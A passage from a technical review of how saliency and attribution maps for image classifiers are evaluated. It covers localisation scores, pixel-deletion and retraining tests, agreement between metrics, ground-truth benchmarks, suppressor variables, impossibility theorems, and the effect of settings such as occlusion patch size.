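*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) describes such measures as testing how well maps align with annotated objects. None of the three formulas includes the classifier.

Suppose an animal covers 25 of an image's 100 pixels, and the classifier uses only the snow around it. A faithful map puts all its scores on the snow, so it misses in the pointing game and gets 0 for both energy share and IoU. Suppose another method does not use the classifier at all and always gives equal scores to the same 30 pixels in the middle of the image. If 20 of them fall on the animal, the energy share is 20/30 = 0.67 and the IoU is 20/(30 + 25 − 20) = 0.57.

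Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues cite several examples of such classifiers. In one experiment, researchers deliberately trained a classifier on pictures of wolves in snow and huskies without snow. It was accurate on similar pictures but mistook a husky in snow for a wolf, and its map highlighted the background. Some COVID-19 detectors relied on the edges of the X-ray, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart instead of the lungs. If these maps had been compared with an outline of the animal or the lungs, they would have scored badly because they revealed the fault.

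*SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) calls annotations a proxy for this reason and reports localisation and faithfulness separately. It also shows that localisation scores depend on a map's resolution. Grad-CAM and related methods use coarse grids, which can't outline a tumour smaller than one grid cell. In its experiments, combining grids of different resolutions raised the pointing-game score by 21 points for the smallest objects and by 1 point for the largest. So a low score on small lesions may come from the coarse grid, even if the network uses the lesion.

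Maps that score better on faithfulness don't necessarily localise objects better either. Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary classifiers with networks trained to give images of the same class similar representations, in *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*. Maps from the contrastive networks tended to score better on faithfulness, but the comparison with object masks was inconclusive.

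Localisation measures are appropriate when the user wants to know where an object is, for example when finding tumours with a classifier trained only on whole-scan labels. They test faithfulness only if there is separate evidence that the classifier uses the object and nothing else.

### Removing the marked pixels

Pixel removal brings the classifier back in. Deletion sorts the pixels by their scores, replaces the most important ones with a neutral value such as the average colour, runs the classifier again, and continues down the list. If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ of $L$ steps, the result is

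$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{k=1}^{L} f(x^{(k)}),$$

which is the area under the curve of scores when the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1. A low value is good, because it means that the score fell early. Insertion starts from a blank image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a high value is good.

Region perturbation, an older version, removes small squares instead of single pixels and reports the area over the curve:

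$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=1}^{L} \big[f(x) - f(x^{(k)})\big].$$

For the same removals this equals $\frac{L}{L+1}\,(f(x) - \text{Deletion})$, so it ranks maps exactly as deletion does.

For example, a picture of a dog might have four patches: left ear, right ear, muzzle and grass. The classifier adds 0.6 to the dog score if at least one ear is visible and 0.4 if the muzzle is visible. The table shows the scores after each step for three maps that order the patches differently.

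| Order of importance in the map | During deletion | Average | During insertion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muzzle, left ear, right ear, grass | 0.6, 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.30 | 0.4, 1, 1, 1 | 0.85 |
| Left ear, muzzle, right ear, grass | 1, 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.40 | 0.6, 1, 1, 1 | 0.90 |
| Grass, right ear, left ear, muzzle | 1, 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.60 | 0, 0.6, 0.6, 1 | 0.55 |

Both measures rank the map that starts with the grass last, but the map that starts with the muzzle does best on deletion and the one that starts with the left ear does best on insertion. Both results are correct, because removing the muzzle lowers the classifier's score more than removing any other single patch, while an ear alone produces a higher score than the muzzle alone.

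Redundant evidence, such as the two ears, can also hide a correct ranking. Removing the left ear changes nothing while the right one is in place, so the first step of deletion gives the same result for the left ear as for the grass. This is a problem in practice because many tests stop early. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, remove at most 15 per cent of the pixels because the images become less and less natural beyond that.

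The main objection to deletion is that it produces unnatural images. A photograph full of grey holes is unlike anything in the training data, and its score may fall because it looks strange, even if the important evidence is still there. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect on ImageNet in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90 per cent of each photograph with the average colour, and the accuracy of a standard network fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent. A new network trained on images with the same kind of damage reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information a network needs was therefore still present, and most of the drop in accuracy came from the images' unfamiliar look.

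Replacing pixels with unrealistic values can also hide the differences between methods. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested maps of a breast MRI classifier and first replaced patches with a black far darker than anything in the scans. All the methods got deletion scores between 0.346 and 0.358, and a random order got 0.355. The classifier was a transformer, a network that processes the image as a set of patches, so they could also leave patches out of the computation. When they did, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and a random order 0.512. Another method, HiResCAM, did worse than Grad-CAM, at 0.417, although both methods' maps highlighted the lesion in the malignant scan shown in the paper. The classifier was right on only 57 per cent of the test scans, so the ranking of methods may not hold for more accurate classifiers.

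### Retraining on the altered images

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called remove and retrain, or ROAR:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network of the same design from scratch on the altered images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Repeat this five times for each method and percentage.

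The new network was trained on images with grey holes, so the holes shouldn't cause errors just by being unfamiliar. A larger drop in its accuracy counts as a better result for the attribution method.

The first test used artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information, and a deliberately wrong ranking that put those four last. When inputs were removed in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, as it would with a good ranking. With retraining, accuracy held until 75 per cent of the inputs were gone and only the four informative ones were left.

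On three large photograph collections, removing the pixels chosen by the plain gradient, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation lowered accuracy no more than removing random pixels did, and often less. An edge filter did at least as well as these methods. SmoothGrad didn't help, but two variants of it far outperformed random removal. One squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

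Later work has shown that these rankings are hard to interpret, partly because the holes left by removed pixels carry information. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) give the hypothetical example of a classifier that reports whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, and removing it leaves a grey hole on the same side. The retrained network can use the hole's position to answer correctly, so its accuracy doesn't fall and the good map gets a bad score.

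They tested for this leak on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network that saw only which pixels had been removed, and none of the remaining image, reached almost 80 per cent accuracy for one of the methods, against 85 per cent with full images. Their analysis splits the information about the class $C$ in an altered image $x'$ into three terms, where $M$ is the mask of removed pixels and $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another:

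$$I(x'; C) = I(x'; C \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x').$$

The left side largely determines the accuracy after retraining, but the test is meant to measure only the first term on the right, the information in the remaining pixel values. The second term is the information the mask reveals about the class. The last term can cancel the second, but only if the mask is hard to make out in the altered image. When the removed pixels are filled with one uniform colour, the mask is fully visible, so the last term is zero and none of the second term is cancelled.

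Rong and colleagues therefore replace each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6 and the four diagonal ones 1/12. This change raised the rank correlation between the ranking of attribution methods obtained by removing the most relevant pixels first and the one obtained by removing the least relevant first from −0.01 to 0.61. Retraining also became almost unnecessary, because the rankings with and without it now correlated at 0.84 or more. The version without retraining, which they call ROAD (remove and debias), needs about 1 per cent of the computing time of the version with it.

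Even with the holes filled, the test is still biased towards maps with large connected patches. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed pixels from photographs of 200 bird species without using any attribution map. They removed either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area, then retrained the classifier. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

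| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 76 | 73 | 71 | 68 | 62 |
| One rectangle | 66 | 44 | 28 | 17 | 5 |

A network can infer scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but not the contents of a large missing rectangle. Song and colleagues therefore blurred the maps of real attribution methods, which makes the removed areas more compact. Blurring can't add information about the network, but it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81, often by small amounts.

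This probably explains part of the success of VarGrad and the squared version of SmoothGrad. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that both tended to remove whole objects, whereas the other methods removed pixels from all over the image. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. Accuracy held until 70 per cent of the pixels had been removed in the order given by integrated gradients or guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth blobs, did much better, and the paper's own method matched it once its maps were smoothed.

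A more serious objection is that ROAR tests a different network from the one the maps describe. In the earlier dataset, two pixels are always equally bright and either one gives the right class score. If the original network uses only the first pixel, a correct map marks that pixel. But once that pixel is removed, the retrained network learns to use the other, its accuracy stays perfect, and the correct map looks worthless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both points. They reply that accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy of the evidence is gone, and that testing several percentages would reveal this. But the drop would show only that the two pixels together contain the evidence for the class, not which one the original network used.

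Song and colleagues give an example of the opposite error, in which two pixels vary independently and the label depends only on the first. If a badly trained network relies on the second pixel, a faithful map marks the second, but removing that pixel leaves the one that determines the label. A fixed map that always marks the first pixel gets a perfect ROAR result without using the network at all. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their comparison because it measures how informative pixels are in the data, and *GANMEX* (2020) interprets it in much the same way. That measurement is useful to someone who wants to know which parts of the images contain information about the class.

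### Whether the measures agree

*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) distinguishes a test's validity, or whether it measures what it should, from its reliability, or whether it gives consistent results. Nobody can establish validity without a ground truth, but a valid test has to be reliable, and reliability can be checked.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed their tests from psychology. They ranked the attribution methods separately on each image and used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how far the rankings agreed. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected from random rankings. A value of 1 means the same ranking on every image, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. They used one network trained on CIFAR-10, four attribution methods and an edge detector. They tested AOPC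 in both removal orders and a "faithfulness" score, which removes single pixels and correlates each drop in the class score with the pixel's attribution.

The highest alpha was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The averages over the 10,000 test images were very precise, but they were little help in predicting which method would do best on the next image.

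The ranking of methods also reversed with the order of removal. Gradient times input and an approximation of Shapley values did well when the most relevant pixels were removed first. When the least relevant were removed first, the edge detector, which doesn't use the network, was among the best. Tomsett and colleagues explain that it gives low scores to large areas of even colour, and painting those over with the average colour destroys little information. Painting over an edge changes its contrast without removing it. The faithfulness score and AOPC are supposed to measure the same property, but their correlations across images were between 0.00 and 0.34 when the most relevant pixels were removed first. Because they tested only one network, Tomsett and colleagues present these results as an illustration of what can go wrong.

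Gevaert and colleagues extended the test to 14 attribution methods and eight datasets, and again found low correlations between most measures. No group of measures was consistently the most reliable, and the ranking of methods changed with the dataset. For example, DeepSHAP did better than DeepLIFT, a related method that needs less computation, on most ImageNet photographs but worse on most handwritten digits.

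A more recent comparison, *DocXEval* (2026), found better agreement on models that process documents. Five faithfulness measures, including AOPC and a faithfulness correlation, correlated strongly with one another, but two others were unrelated to the rest. The better agreement may be partly because *DocXEval* correlated rankings across datasets, models and settings, while Tomsett and colleagues correlated scores for individual images, which are far noisier.

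Some of the disagreement would remain even without noise. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that two measures, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, can rank a pair of explanations in opposite ways. Sufficiency is how much of the score is lost when only the selected part of the input is kept, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is how much is lost when that part is removed, so higher is better. In the dog picture, the left ear alone preserves 0.6 of the score and the muzzle alone 0.4, so the ear is the better explanation by sufficiency. But removing the ear doesn't lower the score, while removing the muzzle lowers it by 0.4, so the muzzle is better by comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete specification, and that whoever picks a measure has to justify it by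 what the explanation is for.

### Choosing a measure

A doctor who wants to know whether a diagnosis depends on the highlighted area needs the deletion test, with replacement pixels that don't look too artificial. Insertion is the right test for whether that area alone would be enough for the diagnosis.

Both of these use only the order of the pixels. Someone who reads the values as amounts of score needs a measure that checks the amounts. Infidelity does this by subtracting many random changes $r$ from the image and comparing the change in score that the map predicts with the real one:

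$$\mathbb{E}_r\Big[\big(\textstyle\sum_i A_i r_i - [f(x) - f(x - r)]\big)^2\Big].$$

Low values are good. A related measure, Sensitivity-n, removes random sets of $n$ pixels and correlates the sum of their attributions with the drop in score. On large images, removing random individual pixels gives very noisy results, but Gevaert and colleagues got steadier ones by removing whole segments.

To choose a method for a new dataset, they recommend a pilot study with many measures on a few images. Their example uses 64 ImageNet photographs. They drop every measure with an alpha below 0.3, keep those that overlap little with one another, and test each attribution method against random scores on the same images. Grad-CAM did better than DeepSHAP on most of the remaining measures but clearly worse on two. One of these deletes whole segments, and the other counts how many pixels must be removed before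 the predicted class changes. Sarpong and Commey advise reporting such disagreements instead of naming one method as the best.

Because the alphas are so low, the method with clearly the best average result may still do worse than another on a particular image. Someone who has to rely on a single map should therefore run the removal test on that image too, and compare the fall in the classifier's score with the fall when random areas of the same size and shape are removed.

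## Testing maps where the right answer is known

Researchers can test maps on cases built to have a ground truth instead of on ordinary photographs. If they control the images, the labels or the network's connections, they can work out which pixels could have affected a score before computing any map.

One way to create a known right answer is to plant a clue in the training images, for instance by putting every dog in front of one kind of background and every bird in front of another. If the network uses this clue, the map should highlight the background. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) checked an earlier benchmark of this kind. They found that a network trained on it could classify the images accurately from either the animal or the background alone, so a map that highlighted the animal might have been right.

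### Planting the only useful clue

To solve this problem, Zhou and colleagues collected 1,200 photographs of each of several bird species, paired species that networks easily confuse, and reassigned the labels within each pair at random, so that the bird no longer helped to predict the label. They then changed part of every image in one of the two new classes with a blur, a shift in brightness or hue, pixel noise or a watermark.

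A network that ignores the change has an expected accuracy of 50 per cent. With 200 test images, its chance of reaching 95 per cent by luck is less than one in $10^{40}$. A network that reaches 95 per cent must therefore be using the change, and its map should show this. Like the energy-based pointing game, the test measures a share of the map's total, in this case the share of the absolute scores that falls on the region $R$ where the change can occur. This share should be close to 100 per cent. For a map with equal scores everywhere, it is only the fraction of the image that $R$ covers.

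$R$ must also cover the places where a mark is missing. Suppose one class has a watermark at the top and the other has one at the bottom. The network may recognise the second class by the empty top edge, and a map that highlights this edge is then correct.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, each on a random pair of species and a random kind of change, and 70 per cent of them passed 95 per cent accuracy. They used the networks that passed to test the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, a family of approximations to Shapley values. No method consistently placed close to 100 per cent of its scores on the changed regions. SHAP did best, with 69 per cent on regions that covered 40 per cent of the image on average, but even its results depended heavily on the kind of change.

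The maps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the network detects the watermark and predicts the other class by default. Methods like LIME also have a mechanical limitation, because greying out a patch can hide a watermark that is there but can't add one that isn't. A doctor who looks only at maps of negative predictions might therefore never learn that the network depends on a hospital's stamp.

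In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues varied how visible the change was. SHAP found large watermarks more easily than small ones, but no other combination of method and change showed a consistent trend. This is a limitation because people most need maps to find artefacts they would otherwise overlook.

They also let the bird regain some of its value by keeping each original label with probability $r$. When both the bird and the change are informative, nobody can say exactly how a map should divide its scores, but Shapley values of the accuracy give a lower limit for the changed region. Take a network with perfect accuracy. If the region comes first, it raises accuracy from 0.5 to 1. If it comes after the bird, it adds at least $1 - r$, because the bird alone gives an accuracy of at most $r$. The average of the two, divided by the total gain of 0.5, is

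$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.5 + 1 - r)}{0.5} = 1.5 - r.$$

With $r = 0.8$, the region should get at least 70 per cent of the attribution. The share SHAP gave to watermarks fell as $r$ rose, as expected. The gradient stayed within the limits only for images that had the watermark. Neither method followed the pattern for the other kinds of change.

### Cutting regions off from the output

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, controlled the network instead of the labels. They started from an older test that arranges four photographs of different classes in a grid, computes a map for one of the classes, and measures the share of positive attribution in the cell containing that class. But a network may use features in a photograph of one dog breed as evidence for another, so attribution outside that cell could be faithful.

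In the stricter version, called DiFull, Rao and colleagues pass each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and give each one its own output. The score for the top left photograph doesn't depend on the other three, so any attribution to them is wrong whatever the weights are. The researchers also put photographs of the same class in the top left and bottom right cells, to catch methods that highlight everything belonging to the class.

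The gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were almost perfect on DiFull, as expected, because the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero. Guided backpropagation did well even though its maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the model's weights. So DiFull can show that a method marks pixels that cannot affect the output, but a good result doesn't show that the scores for the other pixels are right.

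Grad-CAM did mark regions that could not affect the output, and a grid with two positions shows why. Suppose both positions contain the same dog, so that a feature map has the values $F(1) = F(2) = 1$, and the output depends only on the first, $f = F(1)$. The derivatives are 1 and 0. Grad-CAM averages them to a single weight of 1/2 and multiplies both positions by it, which gives the map (1/2, 1/2) instead of the correct (1, 0). Layer-CAM, a variant that skips the averaging, didn't have this fault. RISE, which covers random parts of the image many times and credits whatever was visible when the score was high, also did poorly, because a disconnected pixel gets credit whenever it is visible together with a relevant one.

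Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DiFull is a constructed setting unlike typical networks, and this difference matters for Grad-CAM. In a standard ResNet, a common type of convolutional network, the class score depends only on the average of each final feature map. The derivative is therefore the same at every position, so Grad-CAM loses nothing by averaging it. Averaging can still lose information at earlier layers or in networks that treat positions differently.

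Rao and colleagues also found that integrated gradients and gradient times input did about as well as Grad-CAM on the older grid test when they applied all three at the last convolutional layer. Much of Grad-CAM's usual advantage on such tests therefore comes from explaining only the end of the network, which is easier.

### Removing parts from drawn birds

Both designs mark some pixels as relevant and the rest as irrelevant. A recent benchmark tries to give the amounts too. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, build on FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-drawn birds made of six parts such as beak, wings and tail. The combination of parts determines the class. The correct score of a part $S_j$ is the drop in the class score when the part disappears:

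$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } S_j).$$

This is a deletion test in which the program draws the background behind the removed wing instead of leaving the usual grey hole. The training set includes birds with missing parts, so the test images resemble those the network was trained on.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues reduced the birds to black and white silhouettes in 47 classes and tested six methods. The table gives the overlap of each map with the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match. It also gives the AUC, which measures how well a map separates relevant pixels from random ones, where 0.5 is chance.

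| Method | Overlap | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 |
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 |

LIME ranks first on overlap but last on how well it divides the score among the parts. LIME and KernelSHAP both use segments that follow the bird's outline, so they keep the background dark, but they don't divide the score correctly among the parts. The differences in overlap between methods are small compared with the variation between images, which has a standard deviation above 0.4 for the top three methods.

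The "correct" answer here is itself the result of an attribution method, occlusion with a realistic replacement. It therefore gives redundant parts, like the dog's two ears in the deletion example, a score of zero each. Shapley values would divide the credit between the ears and be rated less accurate as a result. This bias toward similar methods is clearer in the same paper's test on tabular data. There, "removing" an input means lowering it by a hundredth of its range, so the correct answer is almost a derivative. The plain gradient reached an overlap of 0.980 and integrated gradients only 0.642, though the two had tied on the silhouettes.

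*XAI-Units* (2025) controls the data and also sets the network's weights by hand, because the data alone don't determine which function a network learns. However, handmade networks may have little in common with trained ones.

### What the model uses and what is informative

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish two meanings of a correct map. A map can be correct about the data, if it marks the features responsible for the label, or about the model, if it marks the features that influenced the model's output, even if they are irrelevant to the true class. Their benchmark uses the second meaning. The two sets of features usually overlap, but a suppressor belongs only to the second. A suppressor is an input that carries no information about the class by itself but helps the model remove noise from another input.

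Take two pixels, $a$ on an object and $b$ on the wall behind it. The class $z$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability and makes the object brighter or darker. The lighting $d$ affects both pixels equally and is independent of the class:

$$a = z + d, \qquad b = d.$$

The best model is $f = a - b$, which always equals $z$. For an image with $z = 1$ and $d = 3$, the object pixel is $a = 4$ and the wall pixel is $b = 3$. The gradient is (1, −1), so gradient times input gives +4 to the object and −3 to the wall. Integrated gradients and occlusion with a baseline of zero give the same result. The wall gets a score of −3 even though someone who saw only the wall could not predict $z$ better than chance.

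Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) that the −3 is an error. They propose that attribution methods should at least satisfy the statistical association property, which means that an input may get a nonzero attribution only if it is statistically associated with the class. They have shown that the gradient, LRP, LIME, integrated gradients and Shapley values all violate this property.

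Their main argument is that people who use maps to check models, find new signs of a disease or choose what to change assume that a highlighted region is related to the class, and that this can mislead them. A doctor who sees a highlighted wall might reject a good model. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, and normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model corrects for age, and a map that highlights age could lead a researcher to report it as a risk factor. Similarly, a hiring model that puts weight on a protected attribute such as sex may be discriminating, or it may be removing the attribute's influence from the other inputs.

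Haufe and colleagues also point out that the weights alone aren't enough to tell which of these is the case. If $a$ and $b$ varied independently and each carried its own information about the class, the same function $a - b$ would use the wall as evidence. Interpreting the −3 requires knowing how the inputs depend on one another in the data, and most attribution methods don't account for this dependence.

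Tests that remove pixels don't help. Let $d$ take the odd values from −5 to 5 with equal probability. The model is always right with both pixels, but the best possible accuracy without the wall pixel $b$ is only 58 per cent, because most values of $a$ fit either class. For example, $a = 4$ could come from $z = 1$ and $d = 3$ or from $z = -1$ and $d = 5$. A removal test would therefore give a map a higher score for highlighting $b$.

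The reply is that the model does use $b$. If a sticker or a broken sensor raises $b$ from 3 to 5 and leaves $a$ unchanged, the output changes from 1 to −1 and the prediction flips. A map with a zero at $b$ would hide this weakness. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that neither meaning is better in general and that the choice depends on the application. They compare two versions of Shapley values. The interventional version fills in missing inputs without regard to the ones present, so it credits only what the model uses. The observational version fills them in with values that usually occur with the ones present.

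The second version, "true to the data", still doesn't meet Haufe and colleagues' requirement. In the lighting example, knowing either pixel alone leaves the expected output at 0, and knowing both raises it to 1, so observational Shapley values give each pixel 1/2. The wall pixel now gets positive credit, although it is uninformative by itself.

A method called Pattern does meet the requirement in this case. It uses the covariance between each input and the model's output, which is 1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$, so it marks only the object. But Pattern can also mark pixels that the model doesn't use. If a model uses only one of two identical pixels, both have the same covariance with its output, so Pattern marks both.

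These seem best treated as answers to two questions. The −3 correctly describes the arithmetic of $f$ but is wrong as a description of the evidence for the class. Even Clark and colleagues, several of whom are also in Haufe's group, accept that attribution to a suppressor would reflect what a model has learned, but they deny that it would help people check the model's quality.

The dispute also affects the benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues expect a perfect map to place 100 per cent of its attribution inside the changed region. But to tell whether part of a photograph is unnaturally bright, a network may well compare it with its surroundings, which are then suppressors. The 100 per cent standard is therefore too strict for changes in brightness or hue, and more reasonable for an opaque mark. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) paste coloured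 circles, squares and triangles onto crowded *Where's Waldo?* drawings. They count any attribution to the background as an error, because the backgrounds don't predict the shape and the networks are about 99 per cent accurate. This follows only if a correct map must highlight only informative pixels. A network may use the background pixels around a small circle to find its outline in a busy drawing.

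### Impossibility results

Mathematics offers another way to get a known answer, which is to prove that no map can have certain properties at once. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, consider networks built from ReLUs. Such a network is piecewise linear: its inputs fall into regions, and within each region it computes $f(x) = w \cdot x + c$ with fixed weights $w$ and a constant $c$. They ask for two properties:

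- Weak dependence: within a region, the map depends only on $w$ and $c$, so all images in the region get the same map. The plain gradient has this property.
- Completeness, in a broad sense: it must be possible to calculate the score from the map and the image. Maps whose values add up to the score are one example.

No method can guarantee both. A linear function of $d$ pixels has $d + 1$ parameters, but the map has only $d$ numbers, so two different functions must share a map, and you can't tell from the map which function's score is right. With one pixel, for example, $x + 1$ and $x + 5$ have the same gradient. The proof also holds when the map only has to account for the difference from a baseline, as long as the baseline lies in another region.

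The counting argument assumes, without saying so, that the map changes continuously with the parameters. Otherwise a single number could encode two, for instance by alternating their digits. This hardly matters for practical methods, but the argument does have real exceptions. The two properties can coexist if the network has no constants, or if the image and the baseline lie in the same region.

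Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the conflict with integrated gradients. A continuous version of their example is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 3x_2 + 2\max(0, x_1 - 1) - 2\max(0, x_2 - 1).$$

Whenever both inputs exceed 1, this equals $3x_1 + x_2$, so the output is three times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives (10, 6) at the point (4, 4), (4, 4) at (2, 2) and (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5). The larger attribution moves from $x_1$ at (4, 4) to $x_2$ at (1.5, 1.5), although the local function is the same at all three points. Srinivas and Fleuret call this counterintuitive, but the values are correct as contributions, because the output is more sensitive to $x_2$ on the first part of the path from zero, and they are misleading only if read as sensitivities.

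Their own remedy is to give attributions to the network's constants as well as to the pixels. This restores both properties, but the result is no longer a map of the image. When they combine the extra attributions with the pixel attributions in one heatmap, the properties are no longer guaranteed.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask what a user can infer from an attribution about the effect of changing a pixel. Their result covers every method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus a baseline output. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of functions that each depend on one input, each input gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

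One pixel is enough to see the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the pixel's value 3, and compare three models:

$$f_1 = x, \qquad f_2 = \min(2x,\ 6 - x), \qquad f_3 = \min(3x,\ 3).$$

All three scores are 0 at the baseline and 3 at the image, so every complete method assigns the pixel an attribution of 3. But brightening the pixel slightly raises the first score, lowers the second and leaves the third unchanged. The gradient distinguishes the three scores, with values of 1, −1 and 0. The argument extends to many pixels by linearity, since adding functions of the other pixels doesn't change this pixel's attribution.

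The general theorem needs two assumptions. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about, as a black image usually does. And the set of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the image with a piecewise linear function elsewhere, which ReLU networks of reasonable size are. Suppose that the user has to decide from the attribution whether the score rises or falls with a pixel. Let $p$ be the chance of recognising a rising model and $q$ the chance of recognising a falling one, each for the least favourable model of its kind. Then

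$$p + q \le 1,$$

and a coin flip already achieves $p + q = 1$.

This statement concerns the worst case and leaves open whether trained networks behave like $f_2$ often enough to matter. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, with ten networks for each. They took 20 test examples, changed one input at a time by up to a tenth of its range, and checked whether the attribution predicted the direction or the size of the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but every method was about as good as guessing on images.

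The image result is limited because the experiment tested only ten randomly chosen single pixels per image. Few people read a heatmap pixel by pixel, and averages over a region may be more reliable. But the theorem also covers groups of pixels, so if a regional map is reliable, the reason must be some property of trained networks that the theorem's assumptions leave out. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct method of deciding exactly which change to study, making it, and running the model again.

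*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable (the same after the network is retrained) and complete (ranking every pair) all at once. If one network uses the first of two identical pixels and an equally accurate network uses the second, a faithful ranking must put a different pixel first for each network. A ranking that stays the same for both must be wrong about one of them or leave the pair unranked.

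### From constructed cases to ordinary networks

A failure on a constructed case generalizes further than a success. If a method marks a disconnected region even once, its users can no longer assume that every highlighted region affected the output. A method that succeeds on drawn birds may still fail on other images. Haufe and colleagues, who favour such benchmarks, say that a benchmark can refute a method by counterexample but can only partly validate it, because no benchmark covers all the conditions of real data.

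How often a failure occurs in practice depends on how common its cause is outside the constructed test. Redundant evidence, shared lighting and saturated scores are common when ordinary networks classify photographs, so the problems with ears, suppressors and $f_3$ should be common too. Labels unrelated to the object are rare, but a network trained on them has only one thing to learn, so its map should be easier to get right than that of a network that combines a faint artefact with real signs of disease. The poor results of Zhou and colleagues are therefore more worrying than they might seem given the artificial labels.

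They recommend that developers who plan to search for artefacts with maps test their chosen method before looking at the real model. The developers should plant a known artefact in their own images, train a network that has to use it, and see whether the method finds it. The planted artefact should be about as faint as the ones they fear, and they should also look at the maps of images without it.

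## How the method's settings change the map

A method that finds a planted artefact with one set of settings may miss it with another. Two people who explain the same prediction with the same method can get different maps if their settings differ.

The random seed only determines which samples the program draws, and its effect shrinks as the number of samples grows, so a map that changes with the seed is imprecise. Changing the baseline changes what the map measures, because the baseline sets the comparison. Two maps with different baselines may therefore both be right about different comparisons.

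Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, measured how much a method's settings affect its maps. They used 1,735 ImageNet photographs that all four of their classifiers labelled correctly. The classifiers were standard versions of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and versions of both that had gone through adversarial training, which makes a network resist tiny pixel changes that an attacker might use to cause errors. For each photograph, they computed a map with reference settings, changed one setting at a time, and measured how similar the new maps were to the reference. They also scored the maps by localisation, deletion and insertion.

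### Patch size in occlusion

Occluding a patch lowers the classifier's score only if the patch hides enough of the evidence. Suppose an object takes up 4 pixels in the middle of a row of 20. The classifier gives a score of 1 if at least 2 of the object's pixels are visible, 0.5 if one is visible, and 0 if none is.

| Patch width | Largest drop | Number of patch positions with a drop |
|---|---|---|
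| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 8 |

The smallest patch gives a blank map, even though the classifier uses only the object. From a width of 3 pixels upwards, each pixel added to the patch widens the marked stretch by one pixel, and the stretch ends up twice as wide as the object.

Bansal and colleagues saw both effects in 224-by-224-pixel pictures of a tennis ball on a black background. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave blank maps. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the marked area grew with the patch until the marked area was larger than the ball. The right patch size depends on the size of the evidence, which users don't know when they are working with a real photograph.

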